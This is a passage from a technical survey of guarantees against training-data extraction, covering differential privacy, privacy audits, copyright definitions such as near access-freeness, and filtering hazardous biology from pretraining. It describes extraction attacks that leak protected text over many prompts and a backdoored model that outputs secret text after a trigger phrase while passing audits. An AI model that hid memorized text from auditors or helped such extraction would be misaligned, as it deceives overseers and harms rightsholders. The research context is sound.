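| 13 | 200 billion | More than 100% |

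The δ term is still below 1 percent for ten sequences, but it is about 340 percent for thirteen. Because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, the formula then gives no limit on the chance of reconstruction, however hard the text is to guess.

Two web pages with the same text could be enough to exceed thirteen. Google sampled some documents up to seven times when it assembled the training data, and each repetition counts as a separate unit under the guarantee, so the text could end up in 14 sequences. Developers who use DP therefore still need to remove duplicates.

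The table exaggerates the problem because it uses only the two published numbers. ε and δ describe one point on a curve, since the same training run also satisfies the definition with a smaller ε and a larger δ, or the reverse. Accounting methods that use the whole curve, such as Gaussian and Rényi DP, give tighter limits. Under Gaussian DP, a single parameter μ describes the curve, and k copies multiply it by k. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the limit is

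chance of reconstruction ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + kμ)

A procedure with a μ of 0.33 would satisfy VaultGemma's ε and δ. For a passage with a baseline of 10⁻²⁰, the two methods compare as follows:

| Sequences containing the text | Simple formula | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | About 1 in 800 million |
| 13 | No limit | About 1 in 3 million |
| 20 | No limit | 0.4% |
| 30 | No limit | 74% |

These Gaussian figures are illustrative and do not apply to VaultGemma. Its training used random batches, so its curve is not exactly Gaussian, and one published point is not enough to recover the whole curve. A developer who wants to claim the tighter limit has to publish the curve or the settings needed to calculate it.

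Even for pure DP, where δ is zero, multiplying ε by k to account for k copies is too pessimistic. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* derives the exact limit on how much k copies can raise any memorization score between 0 and 1. With an ε of 1 and two copies, the score can rise by at most 0.632, while the usual conversion allows 0.762. But with ten copies, even the exact limit is 0.993, close to the maximum possible rise of 1.

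### Why a protected sequence is not a protected book

An 80,000-word novel contains about 108,000 tokens and fills about 105 of VaultGemma's sequences. A guarantee for the whole novel would have to compare a model trained on all 105 sequences with one trained on none of them, and group privacy gives no useful limit for a group that large.

The sequence-level guarantee still has some value for a novel that appears exactly once in the training data. Each passage lies in one sequence, or two if it crosses a boundary, so the chance of extracting any particular passage stays very low. But the guarantee compares the model with one that trained on the rest of the book. That second model may already encode the characters' names, the setting and the author's favourite phrases, which make the missing passage easier to guess.

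The guarantee is weakest for anything that recurs throughout the book. Each of the 105 sequences can add a little to what the model learns about the hero or the plot, and DP limits only what each sequence contributes. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma can generally supply information that appears in many training sequences. For a famous novel, the web adds more copies, quotations and summaries.

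A developer could make the whole work the protected unit by combining the gradients from all of the work's sequences and clipping the result. Sinha and McKenna recommend something similar, called user-level DP, when the developer knows which records belong to which person. For books, the developer would have to find every copy and quotation of each work and assign it to the right unit. The model would also lose more capability, because clipping would leave a 105-sequence novel with no more influence in each step than a single sequence has now.

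What any of this implies for copyright is a separate question, since a model can infringe without reproducing a protected sequence.

### Testing a claimed ε

A claimed ε depends on a proof and on software that does what the proof describes. If a programmer clips the gradients incorrectly or adds too little noise, the true ε is higher than the claimed one. A privacy audit looks for such errors by attacking the model and calculating the smallest ε consistent with the results.

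Older audits trained the model hundreds of times, with and without a chosen record, which is impossible for a large language model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to do it with one training run:

1. Prepare a set of test records, known as canaries.
2. Toss a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data.
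3. Train the model once.
4. Score each canary by how strongly the model seems to have learned it.
5. Guess that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not. Make no guess about the rest.
6. Count the correct guesses.

If δ is negligible, DP limits the chance that each guess is right to

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

The expected share of correct guesses is at most 73 percent when ε is 1 and 88 percent when ε is 2. If an auditor gets 800 of 1,000 guesses right, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that ε is at least about 1.16. This refutes a claim that ε is at most 1 but is consistent with a claim that it is at most 2.

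Steinke and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier with a proven ε of at most 4. With access to the weights at every step of training, they showed that ε was at least 1.8, so the true value could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4. Like an extraction test, an audit can therefore refute a claim but not confirm it.

Outsiders can't normally run this audit, because someone has to insert the canaries before training. Developers can plan for it. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes the open-source library behind VaultGemma and its tools for clipping, adding noise and auditing. For models already released, *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes comparing texts known to be in the training data with texts known not to be. Because these texts weren't assigned at random, the two groups may differ in other ways, such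 as date or subject, and the method has to correct for that.

The strength of an audit also depends on how hard the canary is to guess. An auditor who plants a random four-digit number and extracts it half the time has shown only that ε is at least about 8.5, since anyone could guess the number once in 10,000 attempts. With a random 20-digit number, the same success rate would show that ε is at least 45. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* requires a valid audit to use a canary so hard to guess that extracting it would refute the claim.

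Audits can also miss deliberate deception. The same paper describes a model that outputs a secret text word for word after a trigger phrase, yet passes the audits in common use. Most of those audits measure only the probability the model assigns to the text in its normal context, and there the model behaves like one that was never trained on the text. An auditor who suspects the developer of deception needs access to the training code and records as well as the finished model.

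### Whether useful values of ε are too large

A common objection to DP is that models are only useful when ε is so large that the guarantee means little. For example, Hayes and colleagues' image classifiers were right 61.9 percent of the time with an ε of 1, 89.1 percent with an ε of 10, and 93.9 percent without DP. An ε of 10 lowers accuracy only slightly, but it allows an attacker to correctly guess whether a record was in the training data more than 99.99 percent of the time.

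That matters if being in the data is itself the secret, as it would be for a list of patients at a clinic. For reconstruction, the acceptable ε depends on how hard the text is to guess. Ignoring δ, the limit stays below an acceptable probability τ if

ε ≤ ln(τ / κ)

where κ is the chance that the attacker's whole list of guesses would contain the text without access to the model. With τ at 1 percent, this gives:

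| What the attacker wants | Chance of one guess being right | Largest ε for one guess | Largest ε for 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50-token passage from a novel | 10⁻²⁰ | 41 | 34 |
| A seven-digit phone number | 1 in 10 million | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| A house number on a known street | 1 in 200 | 0.7 | None |

The objection therefore holds for short secrets that an attacker can nearly guess already, but not for long passages that appear once, for which even an ε of 30 gives real protection. Balle and colleagues make the general point that a large ε can still prevent reconstruction when the record is complex and the attacker knows little about it.

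Measured extraction also tends to disappear at values of ε for which the formula promises little. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on data that contained 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether it supplied the rest. The table shows how many copies it took before they could extract at least half of the values:

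| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Clipping only | DP with ε of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

The attacks extracted nothing from any model trained with DP, even when the training data contained 50 copies of a record. At the δ used, 10⁻⁵, the simple group formula gives no limit for four or more copies. In two of the models, part of the protection came from clipping alone, which provides no guarantee. The loss in performance varied from model to model.

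Membership inference attacks show a similar gap. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that several attacks did little better than chance against a Llama 3.2 1B model fine-tuned with differential privacy at ε = 10.

These results show how particular attacks performed, and stronger ones may do better. Only 80 of the values in Noor and colleagues' data had 50 copies, so by the rule of three, finding none of them in one training run is consistent with an extraction rate of nearly 4 percent. The near-optimal attack on image classifiers also shows that measured reconstruction can nearly reach the limit. But that attacker saw the gradients from every training step, which a developer can keep secret even when it publishes the weights.

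A developer can therefore reasonably choose an ε of 5 or 10 for a model that has to be useful, as long as the certificate distinguishes the limit from the attack measurements. The developer can guarantee the limit against any attack for a passage that appears once, but can report only that the listed attacks failed to recover a phone number that appears in 50 records.

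## Guarantees designed for copyright

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one text, including its facts and ideas. Copyright protects only the author's expression, not facts or ideas, so a guarantee designed for copyright could let a model learn more. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed such a guarantee, called near access-freeness (NAF). In the United States, a copyright claimant has to prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the output is substantially similar to it. NAF therefore compares a model with one that had no access to the work.

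### Near access-freeness

For each protected work c, the developer names a safe model that never trained on c. The developer's own model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(y | x)

Adding up both sides over all the outputs that are substantially similar to c gives

chance of copying c ≤ 2ᵏ × chance that the safe model copies c

The parameter k counts bits, and each extra bit doubles the limit. Suppose the safe model has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of producing a certain passage by accident. If k is 10, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁷, which is negligible. If k is 60, the limit is 1.2 percent. If k is 67 or more, the limit exceeds 100 percent and so has no effect.

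A user can also paste in a passage and ask the model to repeat it. The safe model would repeat it too, so the inequality allows this. Vyas and colleagues think this is the right result, since nobody blames a word processor when someone pastes copyrighted text into it.

NAF restricts only what a model outputs. Vyas and colleagues accept that a model whose weights encode its entire training set could satisfy the definition, as long as it never generates anything similar to the protected works. Such a model could still infringe under the Munich rulings.

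### Combining two models

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in half and train one model on each half. If every work appears in only one half, one of the two models is always safe for it. For each possible answer, their algorithm takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

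p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two models, and Z(x) is the total before rescaling. The table adapts an example from the paper, in which each model has memorized one work and outputs it half the time:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller value | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poem from the first half of the data | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A lyric from the second half | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
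| An original answer | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Another original answer | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Each model copies half the time, but the combined model never does. Rescaling doubled the other probabilities, so k is 1. In general, k for a given prompt is at most log₂(1/Z), which is close to zero when the two models mostly agree.

Finding the smaller probability for every possible text is impractical, so the paper also offers a version that generates answers with any model, including one trained on all the data, until one passes a test. An answer fails if its probability under that model is more than 2ᵏ times its probability under either safe model. Discarding answers weakens the guarantee slightly. For example, if half the answers fail, the true k is one bit higher than the k used in the test.

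Both versions depend on how the training data is split. If a lyric appears on two websites and one copy goes into each half, both models can memorize it, and the smaller of the two probabilities they assign to it may still be high. The developer therefore has to find related copies first and put them in the same half, which involves all the difficulties of deduplication.

### Budgets larger than the text

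*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) avoids the split by using a small safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method blends the safe model's probabilities with those of a stronger model, and a budget limits how far the blend may move from the safe model. Any unused budget carries over to later tokens. Across six pairs of models, the method removed up to 75 percent of the difference in copying between the strong model and the safe one, measured on passages from 16 novels. With Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model, it took about 1.1 times as much computation as running Llama alone.

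The guarantee is much weaker than these results, because the budget grows with every token. Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, compares the budget with the number of bits needed to produce a protected text. A text needs b bits if the safe model gives it a probability of 2⁻ᵇ. The guarantee cannot rule out that text if the budget is b bits or more. At the setting He and colleagues used, a 200-token reply has a budget of about 866 bits, while a typical 50-token extract from a novel needs about 231. The budget was larger than the number of bits needed for each of the 758 passages Vijayavallabh tested, so the guarantee excluded none of them. The 75 percent reduction is a test result and has the usual limits of testing.

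A smaller budget can still let a text appear often, because this guarantee limits an average over outputs. Even a budget of half the bits a text needs would allow the text to appear about half the time. At the one published setting that gave a 50-token passage any protection, the guarantee still allowed the passage to appear up to 63 percent of the time. In the main comparison, language models acting as judges found the answers no better than the safe model's.

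In Vijayavallabh's simpler method, the safe model writes n complete drafts and the software chooses the best. A text can be chosen only if it is among the drafts, so its chance of being the output is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single draft. With 64 drafts, k is 6, however long the reply is. But the stronger model writes nothing, so the answers can be no better than the safe model's best drafts. The largest openly licensed model that passed Vijayavallabh's vetting has 7 billion parameters. Writing the drafts takes about 22 times as much compute as anchored decoding.

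### Two ways to copy from a protected model

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness (NAF) and still let people copy its training data. The proofs use models built to allow copying, so an ordinary model that satisfies NAF may allow much less.

**A prompt that contains only ideas.** Suppose the training software builds a lookup table that lists each work under a description of its ideas. When a prompt matches a description, the model returns the work. Otherwise it writes something in the usual way. Now apply the two-model algorithm:

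1. The work is in the first half of the data, so the first model returns it with a probability of 1 and gives every other text zero.
2. The second model has no entry for the description. It writes freely and has, say, a 10⁻²⁰ chance of producing the work by accident.
3. The smaller probability is 10⁻²⁰ for the work and zero for everything else.
4. Rescaling turns 10⁻²⁰ into 1, so the combined model always returns the work.

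In Cohen's example, a user asks for rhyming advice about facing fear and loneliness in life, and the model could return the whole of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, even though the user has supplied none of Seuss's wording. The inequality still holds, but k for this prompt is about 66 bits, exactly enough to raise the limit to 100 percent.

Some evidence suggests that this can happen without a lookup table. Cohen recounts an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators protected by a variant of the rejection method. With an image's original caption as the prompt, a single attempt produced an infringing image 0.4 percent of the time, and repeated attempts raised the rate to 13.6 percent. With optimized prompts, the rates were 8.5 and 77.4 percent. The variant fixed the share of answers to reject instead of fixing k, so the published theorem does not directly apply to it. Cohen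 still considers the results strong evidence of weakness.

**Many prompts that each leak a little.** A developer could block the lookup attack by enforcing the same low k for every prompt. But the guarantee covers one answer at a time. Suppose the training data consists of these 12 bits:

101100111010

The safe model ignores the data and answers every prompt with three random bits, so any particular answer has a probability of 1/8. The protected model answers the first prompt with 101, the second with 100, the third with 111 and the fourth with 010. Each answer is eight times as probable as it would be under the safe model. Since 8 is 2³, the protected model satisfies NAF with k = 3. Yet its four answers together reproduce the entire dataset. At three bits per prompt, reconstructing the 231 bits of a typical 50-token passage would take 77 prompts.

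A k below 1 only slows this down. With a k of 0.1, the model can give the correct bit 53.6 percent of the time instead of 50. If the user repeats the prompt about a thousand times and takes the more common answer, that answer will be right about 99 percent of the time.

By the same arithmetic, choosing among 64 drafts can leak up to six bits per reply. Vijayavallabh therefore calculates that the guarantee for a passage assembled piece by piece runs out after 38 replies. It would run out that fast only if the software that picks the drafts were helping the attacker. Differential privacy avoids this weakness because its guarantee covers any number of prompts.

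### Tainted models and clean rooms

Cohen calls a training method tainted if a single fixed procedure can use the trained model to copy from any training dataset. The procedure is given only the model and the ideas of a work in the dataset, and more than 99 percent of the time it must produce something substantially similar to a work in the dataset. Because the same procedure has to work for every possible dataset, nobody could have written the protected wording into it beforehand, so the copied expression must come from the model. Both of Cohen's constructions are tainted, and Cohen argues that any worthwhile definition of copyright protection has to exclude such methods.

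Cohen's alternative borrows from the way companies imitate a rival's product without copying it. Engineers in a "clean room" receive a description of what the product does but never see the product, so any resemblance in their version is independent. The equivalent for a language model is to imagine the same person using a model trained without the work or anything derived from it. Two numbers then define the guarantee:

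- β is the highest chance that the person would copy in the clean room.
- κ is the highest chance that the person copies when using the real model. (In the reconstruction bounds for differential privacy, the same letter stood for the chance of a correct guess.)

Cohen calls a person β-blameless if their chance of copying in the clean room is at most β. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless person has at most a κ chance of copying with the real model. The definition covers everything a person does with the model, including sending many prompts and editing the results. It also accounts for what they already know. Someone who owns *Green Eggs and Ham* can write a children's book with the model's help and remain blameless if they would be unlikely to copy Seuss without a model trained on the book.

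No experiment has measured how small β can be. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious person could keep β to one in a million or one in a billion, but admits having no good argument for this beyond the observation that people avoid copying every day.

### Why the dataset must be golden

Differential privacy makes training clean in this sense, but only if the dataset is golden, Cohen's term for a dataset in which at most one item derives from any given copyrighted work. Such a dataset could contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of the cover, but not both. It could contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, which is out of copyright, as long as they don't borrow from one another.

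The proof shows why this matters:

1. Take one copyrighted work c. In a golden dataset, at most one item derives from it, so the clean-room dataset is the real one minus at most one item.
2. Differential privacy limits the effect of removing one item. A β-blameless user's chance of copying c is therefore at most e^ε β + δ.
3. Add this up over all N copyrighted works that the dataset draws on, and add β for the works it does not draw on.

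The result is

κ = (e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ

If two items derive from the same work, group privacy turns the factor e^ε into e^(2ε). When ε is 5, the factor rises from about 148 to about 22,000.

The differential privacy must also protect whole items. VaultGemma's sequence-level guarantee would not be enough, because even one copy of a novel fills many sequences.

Cohen illustrates the formula with Stephen King, who might accept a one in a billion risk of copying in a new novel, and a person writing a wedding toast, who might accept 10 percent. With an ε of 5, a negligible δ and 200,000 works, the novelist needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ and the toast writer needs about 3 × 10⁻⁹. (The paper gives 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁶, which do not follow from its theorem.) The toast writer's β is near the limit of what Cohen thinks a careful person can achieve. The novelist's is far beyond that limit, so he would do better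 to write without the model.

Smaller collections give more useful limits. With an ε of 1 and 10,000 works, keeping the risk to 1 percent requires a β of about 4 in ten million. Cohen also expects the factor N to be far too pessimistic, because a request for a realistic picture of a bird carries no risk of copying the Cat in the Hat.

Building a golden dataset is harder than removing duplicates, because someone has to judge which works derive from which, and the original might not be in the collection. Cohen thinks this is feasible but expensive for tens of thousands of items, and hopeless for the data needed to train a large model from scratch. Buying licences for everything would not be enough. If a licensed parody and a licensed poster both reproduce the same film character, the model could learn the character from the two together and output it in ways that neither licence allows.

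The realistic use is therefore fine-tuning on a small, carefully checked collection, which does nothing for books that the model has already memorized.

### Protecting a fine-tuned model

*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) adapts NAF for companies that fine-tune models on private records. It starts from a weakness in the two-model algorithm. Suppose the next token is a digit. One model has memorized the record and gives 0 a probability of 91 percent and each other digit 1 percent. The other model has never seen the record and gives every digit 10 percent. The algorithm takes the smaller probability for each digit, which is 10 percent for 0 and 1 percent for each of the others, and rescales these to sum to 100 percent. This raises 0 to 53 percent, so the memorized digit is still by far the most likely.

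This happens because a spike on one token pushes down the probabilities of all the others. Their method corrects for it in three steps:

1. Divide each token's probability by the geometric mean of all the tokens' probabilities. This shows how strongly a model prefers each token to a typical one.
2. For each fine-tuned model, keep these values for the ten tokens where fine-tuning made the most important difference. For the remaining tokens, about 32,000 of them, use the values from the original model before fine-tuning.
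3. Take the smaller value for each token and rescale.

In the example, the division alone reduces the chance of the digit 0 from 53 to 15 percent.

For 99 percent of the tested prompts, k was at most 0.004 per token, compared with 11.6 for the older algorithm. These values are exponents of e, not 2, so they correspond to factors of about 1.004 and 109,000. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because its k limits the relative values from step 1. Converting that into a limit on actual probabilities requires another factor, which Segal and colleagues expect to be small for most prompts but do not limit in advance. The 99 percent figure also comes from sample prompts, so a certificate should not present 0.004 as a worst case.

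The guarantee assumes that, for every sensitive record, at least one of the two models never trained on it or on anything equivalent in meaning. A customer whose details appear in both halves of the data has no guarantee. The analysis also assumes that attackers can see the output probabilities but not the weights of the two fine-tuned models, either of which may have memorized its half of the data. The limits apply to a likelihood ratio, which compares a token's probability under the protected model with its probability under a similar model that did not train on the record. That ratio is the best possible evidence for an attacker only under certain conditions, and Segal and colleagues leave open whether stronger attacks exist when those conditions fail.

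The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for 50 passes over the data to encourage memorization, with 3,000 examples in each half. One dataset paired invented names with ten-digit identity numbers, and another contained abstracts of mathematics papers. The attacker supplied a name or the beginning of an abstract, then extracted the rest one token at a time.

| Protection | Identity numbers extracted in full | Tokens of training abstracts guessed correctly | Accuracy on new abstracts |
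|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 84% | 47% |
| Older two-model algorithm | 15% | 69% | 50% |
| New method | Less than 0.1% | 46% | 50% |

The protection did not visibly reduce accuracy. The attacker guessed 46 percent of tokens correctly with the new method, compared with 38 percent for abstracts that the unprotected model had never seen, which suggests that a little memorized text still leaks.

Generating text takes more computation than usual, because every token requires calculations from three models, the original and the two fine-tuned ones. The models can run in parallel on one processor, and Segal and colleagues expect only a modest delay, based on earlier work with similar methods. Training takes about as much computation as usual, since each fine-tuned model sees only half the data. Segal and colleagues do not claim that the method works for training a model from scratch.

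### Whether copyright can be reduced to privacy

Niva Elkin-Koren, Uri Hacohen, Roi Livni and Shay Moran argue that copyright cannot be reduced to privacy. Their objection applies to both NAF and differential privacy, because both measure how much a model depends on one work, which is not the test in copyright law. According to Cohen, they find such definitions too strict in some ways and too lenient in others.

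The definitions are too strict because they restrict lawful uses. Anyone may use a work's facts and ideas, and fair use allows some copying of its expression. A critic may quote two lines of a new poem in a review, but a model required to behave as if it had never seen the poem can't supply them. The definitions are also too lenient, because leaving the poem out of the training data does little to stop a model from reproducing lines that fifty reviews quote.

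The same four scholars also co-wrote the more recent paper by Haviv and colleagues, which explains why this is hard to do with a formula. Before comparing two works, an American court filters out everything copyright does not protect, whereas a count of bits treats protected and unprotected elements alike. What copyright protects can also change over time. A fictional character may gain protection as its author develops it, and a programming interface can lose protection once it becomes an industry standard.

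Cohen agrees with all of this but calls it a reply to a claim that nobody made. The aim is to find conditions that are sufficient to prevent infringement, and such conditions may be stricter than the law. A condition that is too lenient would not prevent infringement, which is why the theorem requires a golden dataset. Cohen also leaves it to lawyers to determine which works are substantially similar and which elements are mere ideas. The proofs take those answers as given and hold however a court decides them.

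This is a good answer for a developer who wants to avoid infringement and can accept a less useful model. It does not address the complaint that overly strict filters would block uses that the law deliberately protects. That complaint matters if regulators ever require such a guarantee.

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023) raise a sharper objection in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*. Under NAF, a developer could argue that a model without access to the work would have been about as likely to produce the same output, but copyright law has no such defence. They build on a hypothetical by the judge Learned Hand, in which someone who has never read Keats independently writes the "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and owns the copyright in the new poem. A person who copies the second poet's ode can't escape liability by pointing out that Keats's identical ode was also available to copy.

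Copying can infringe copyright even when it is unintentional. A court found George Harrison liable for "My Sweet Lord" because he had subconsciously reused the melody of "He's So Fine". Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann think this precedent fits generative AI surprisingly well.

Cohen concedes that if an output is substantially similar to a work in the training data, the developer did have access to that work, regardless of any proof about a hypothetical model. But NAF can make such outputs rare. *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety* (2024) likewise accepts that NAF can reduce the risk of infringement, but not that it would be a valid defence. A developer can therefore use these guarantees to estimate how often it will face a claim, but should not expect them to defeat one. The same caution applies to any certificate that exempts predictable text because a model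 trained without the work would also have produced it.

### Who each guarantee protects

NAF applies to every prompt, whoever types it. To the extent that k is small for a given prompt, it therefore protects the rightsholder against a single request from anyone, including a would-be pirate. It also reassures an innocent user who sends one request. Neither the rightsholder nor the user has a useful guarantee once somebody can send thousands of requests.

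Clean-room protection is a guarantee to users. Cohen wants to protect people who act carefully but still receive somebody else's text, because they cannot reliably recognise it. The definition depends on results rather than motives, so someone who types only the title of a novel, hoping to read it for free, counts as blameless. A model that never trained on the novel could not supply it. The guarantee therefore covers this user, which also protects the rightsholder. It does not cover a person who would have copied the book even without the model's help.

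Nobody, not even the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen therefore proposes a simpler rule, under which the provider pays for copying if the copied work appears too often in the training data, and the user pays otherwise. Experts for both sides could examine the data and testify. By contrast, OpenAI's terms exclude outputs that the user has modified or combined with other companies' products, so applying those terms may require reconstructing how the user made the work.

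The rule gives providers a reason to clean their data, although altered copies and quotations would complicate the count. It is a proposal about what the law should be. Under current American law, users may be liable no matter how careful they were, and the rightsholder does not have to accept a private agreement about who pays.

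## Certifying that hazardous information is absent

Copyright guarantees are meant to block an author's wording but leave the facts free to use. With dangerous technical knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, the hazard lies in the facts themselves. A model that explains a method in new words would pass every test of textual similarity, but the user would learn as much as from a quotation.

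### Why the claim has to change

A model may be able to answer a dangerous question even if no training document contains the answer. For example, suppose one web page mentions that a company never changed the factory code on its storeroom locks, and another lists the factory codes for every make of lock. Neither page gives the storeroom code, but a model trained on both might work it out. Unlike an excluded book that a model recovers from near copies, the code could be recovered without any copy in the training data.

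The developer therefore has to exclude a body of knowledge, which has no clear boundary and no reference text to search for. Scattered fragments can be enough for a model to learn it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional scraps in its English training documents.

A copyright certificate can use the baseline to exempt a passage that any model would have predicted. A certificate for hazardous information cannot also make this exemption, because a dangerous answer is just as dangerous if a model could have inferred it from ordinary textbooks.

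Differential privacy does not help certify that hazardous information is absent, because it does not hide what many protected units share, such as a method that 1,000 documents describe. Treating all documents on the subject as one unit would solve this in theory, but the developer would first have to find them all, and could then delete them instead.

A certifier therefore has to measure what the model can do, usually by asking it questions, instead of comparing its outputs with a protected text.

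### Filtering a subject out of the training data

The most thorough public experiment is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing text on dual-use biology, which is knowledge that can serve both medicine and weapons. Their filter had four steps:

1. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats.
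2. Software searched every training document for these terms. About 92 percent of the documents contained too few of them to need a closer look and stayed in the data.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the unwanted material.
4. The software deleted the documents that scored above a threshold.

The classifier used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage.

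To measure the result safely, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to threats but harmless in itself. The questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. So they made two harder versions. In the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In the second, they scored each answer separately, so the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. They showed no overall loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and reasoning.

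The researchers then trained the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

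This is strong evidence that filtering keeps knowledge out of the weights, but 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training data. The test took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run it could run a longer one at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle may be obtaining suitable data, since creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, but they have not tested how much protection this difficulty gives.

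The researchers also wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed their knowledge of the subject but not their ability to use a text about it. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied text, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood further training and supplied text together.

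*Deep Ignorance* points out that a search tool adds limited danger in such cases, because a person could read the same pages without the model. That is reasonable for a small model that only finds the answer in an abstract, but less reassuring for a leading model of late 2026, which can explain a difficult paper and combine it with others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, also treats online retrieval as a limit on what excluding information from training can guarantee. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien, who led the research for *Deep Ignorance*, warns that filtering alone is not enough for models whose weights are published, and worries that companies regard it as a robust solution.

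A certificate based on filtering should therefore state that it covers only knowledge stored in the weights. A product with a search tool needs a separate test with the tool enabled.

Outsiders can rarely check how a commercial developer filtered its data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered the training data of its open-weight model for harmful content, especially on biosecurity. But Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that companies reveal very little about this stage of training. Without the filter's settings and error rates, such a statement cannot replace a test of the model.

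### Effects on dangerous and ordinary knowledge

Anthropic's first published experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. On WMDP questions, filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Since guessing scores 25 percent, the share of the model's advantage over guessing that remained was

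(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

Filtering therefore removed a third of the measured knowledge. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing on the hazardous-knowledge test, so the test had little room to show an effect in either direction. Tests of prose, code, mathematics and natural science showed no significant drop. Chen and colleagues did not test the effect of further training but recommended that later work do so.

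They also found that a classifier's test score is a poor guide to how well it filters. Their most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a large model that followed written instructions. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. This failure would not appear in a certificate that lists only the filter's accuracy.

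Two studies from 2026 suggest that filtering works better as models grow. Rathi (Anthropic and Stanford) and Radford (independent) removed medicine and tried to keep biology, because small models can learn medicine well enough to be tested on it. Their best method hides individual medical words and phrases and keeps the rest of each document.

Filtering the training data by word left the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, no better at predicting medical text than a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For filtering by document, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The models trained on data filtered by word scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They lost a little ability in biology and none in unrelated subjects.

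These results depend on good labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added labelling errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. They also warn that a text can teach a dangerous skill without looking dangerous, so the classifier would miss it. Medical text is probably easier to find in a collection of web pages than text from a narrow specialism that shares most of its terms with ordinary biology, because medicine is a large subject with a distinctive vocabulary.

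*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. It also introduced an alternative, GRAM, which adds a small removable module to the model for each sensitive subject. During training, a text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about the subject. One training run can therefore produce a version with the virology module for a vetted laboratory and a version without it for everyone else.

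GRAM came close to the results of filtering at every model size, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened as the models grew. The researchers scored each model by the fraction of training an unfiltered model needed to match its performance. In a test on children's stories, a model that had never seen stories on a certain topic still scored 0.65, because general knowledge of English was enough to reach that level. A certifier should therefore not expect a model without the data to score zero.

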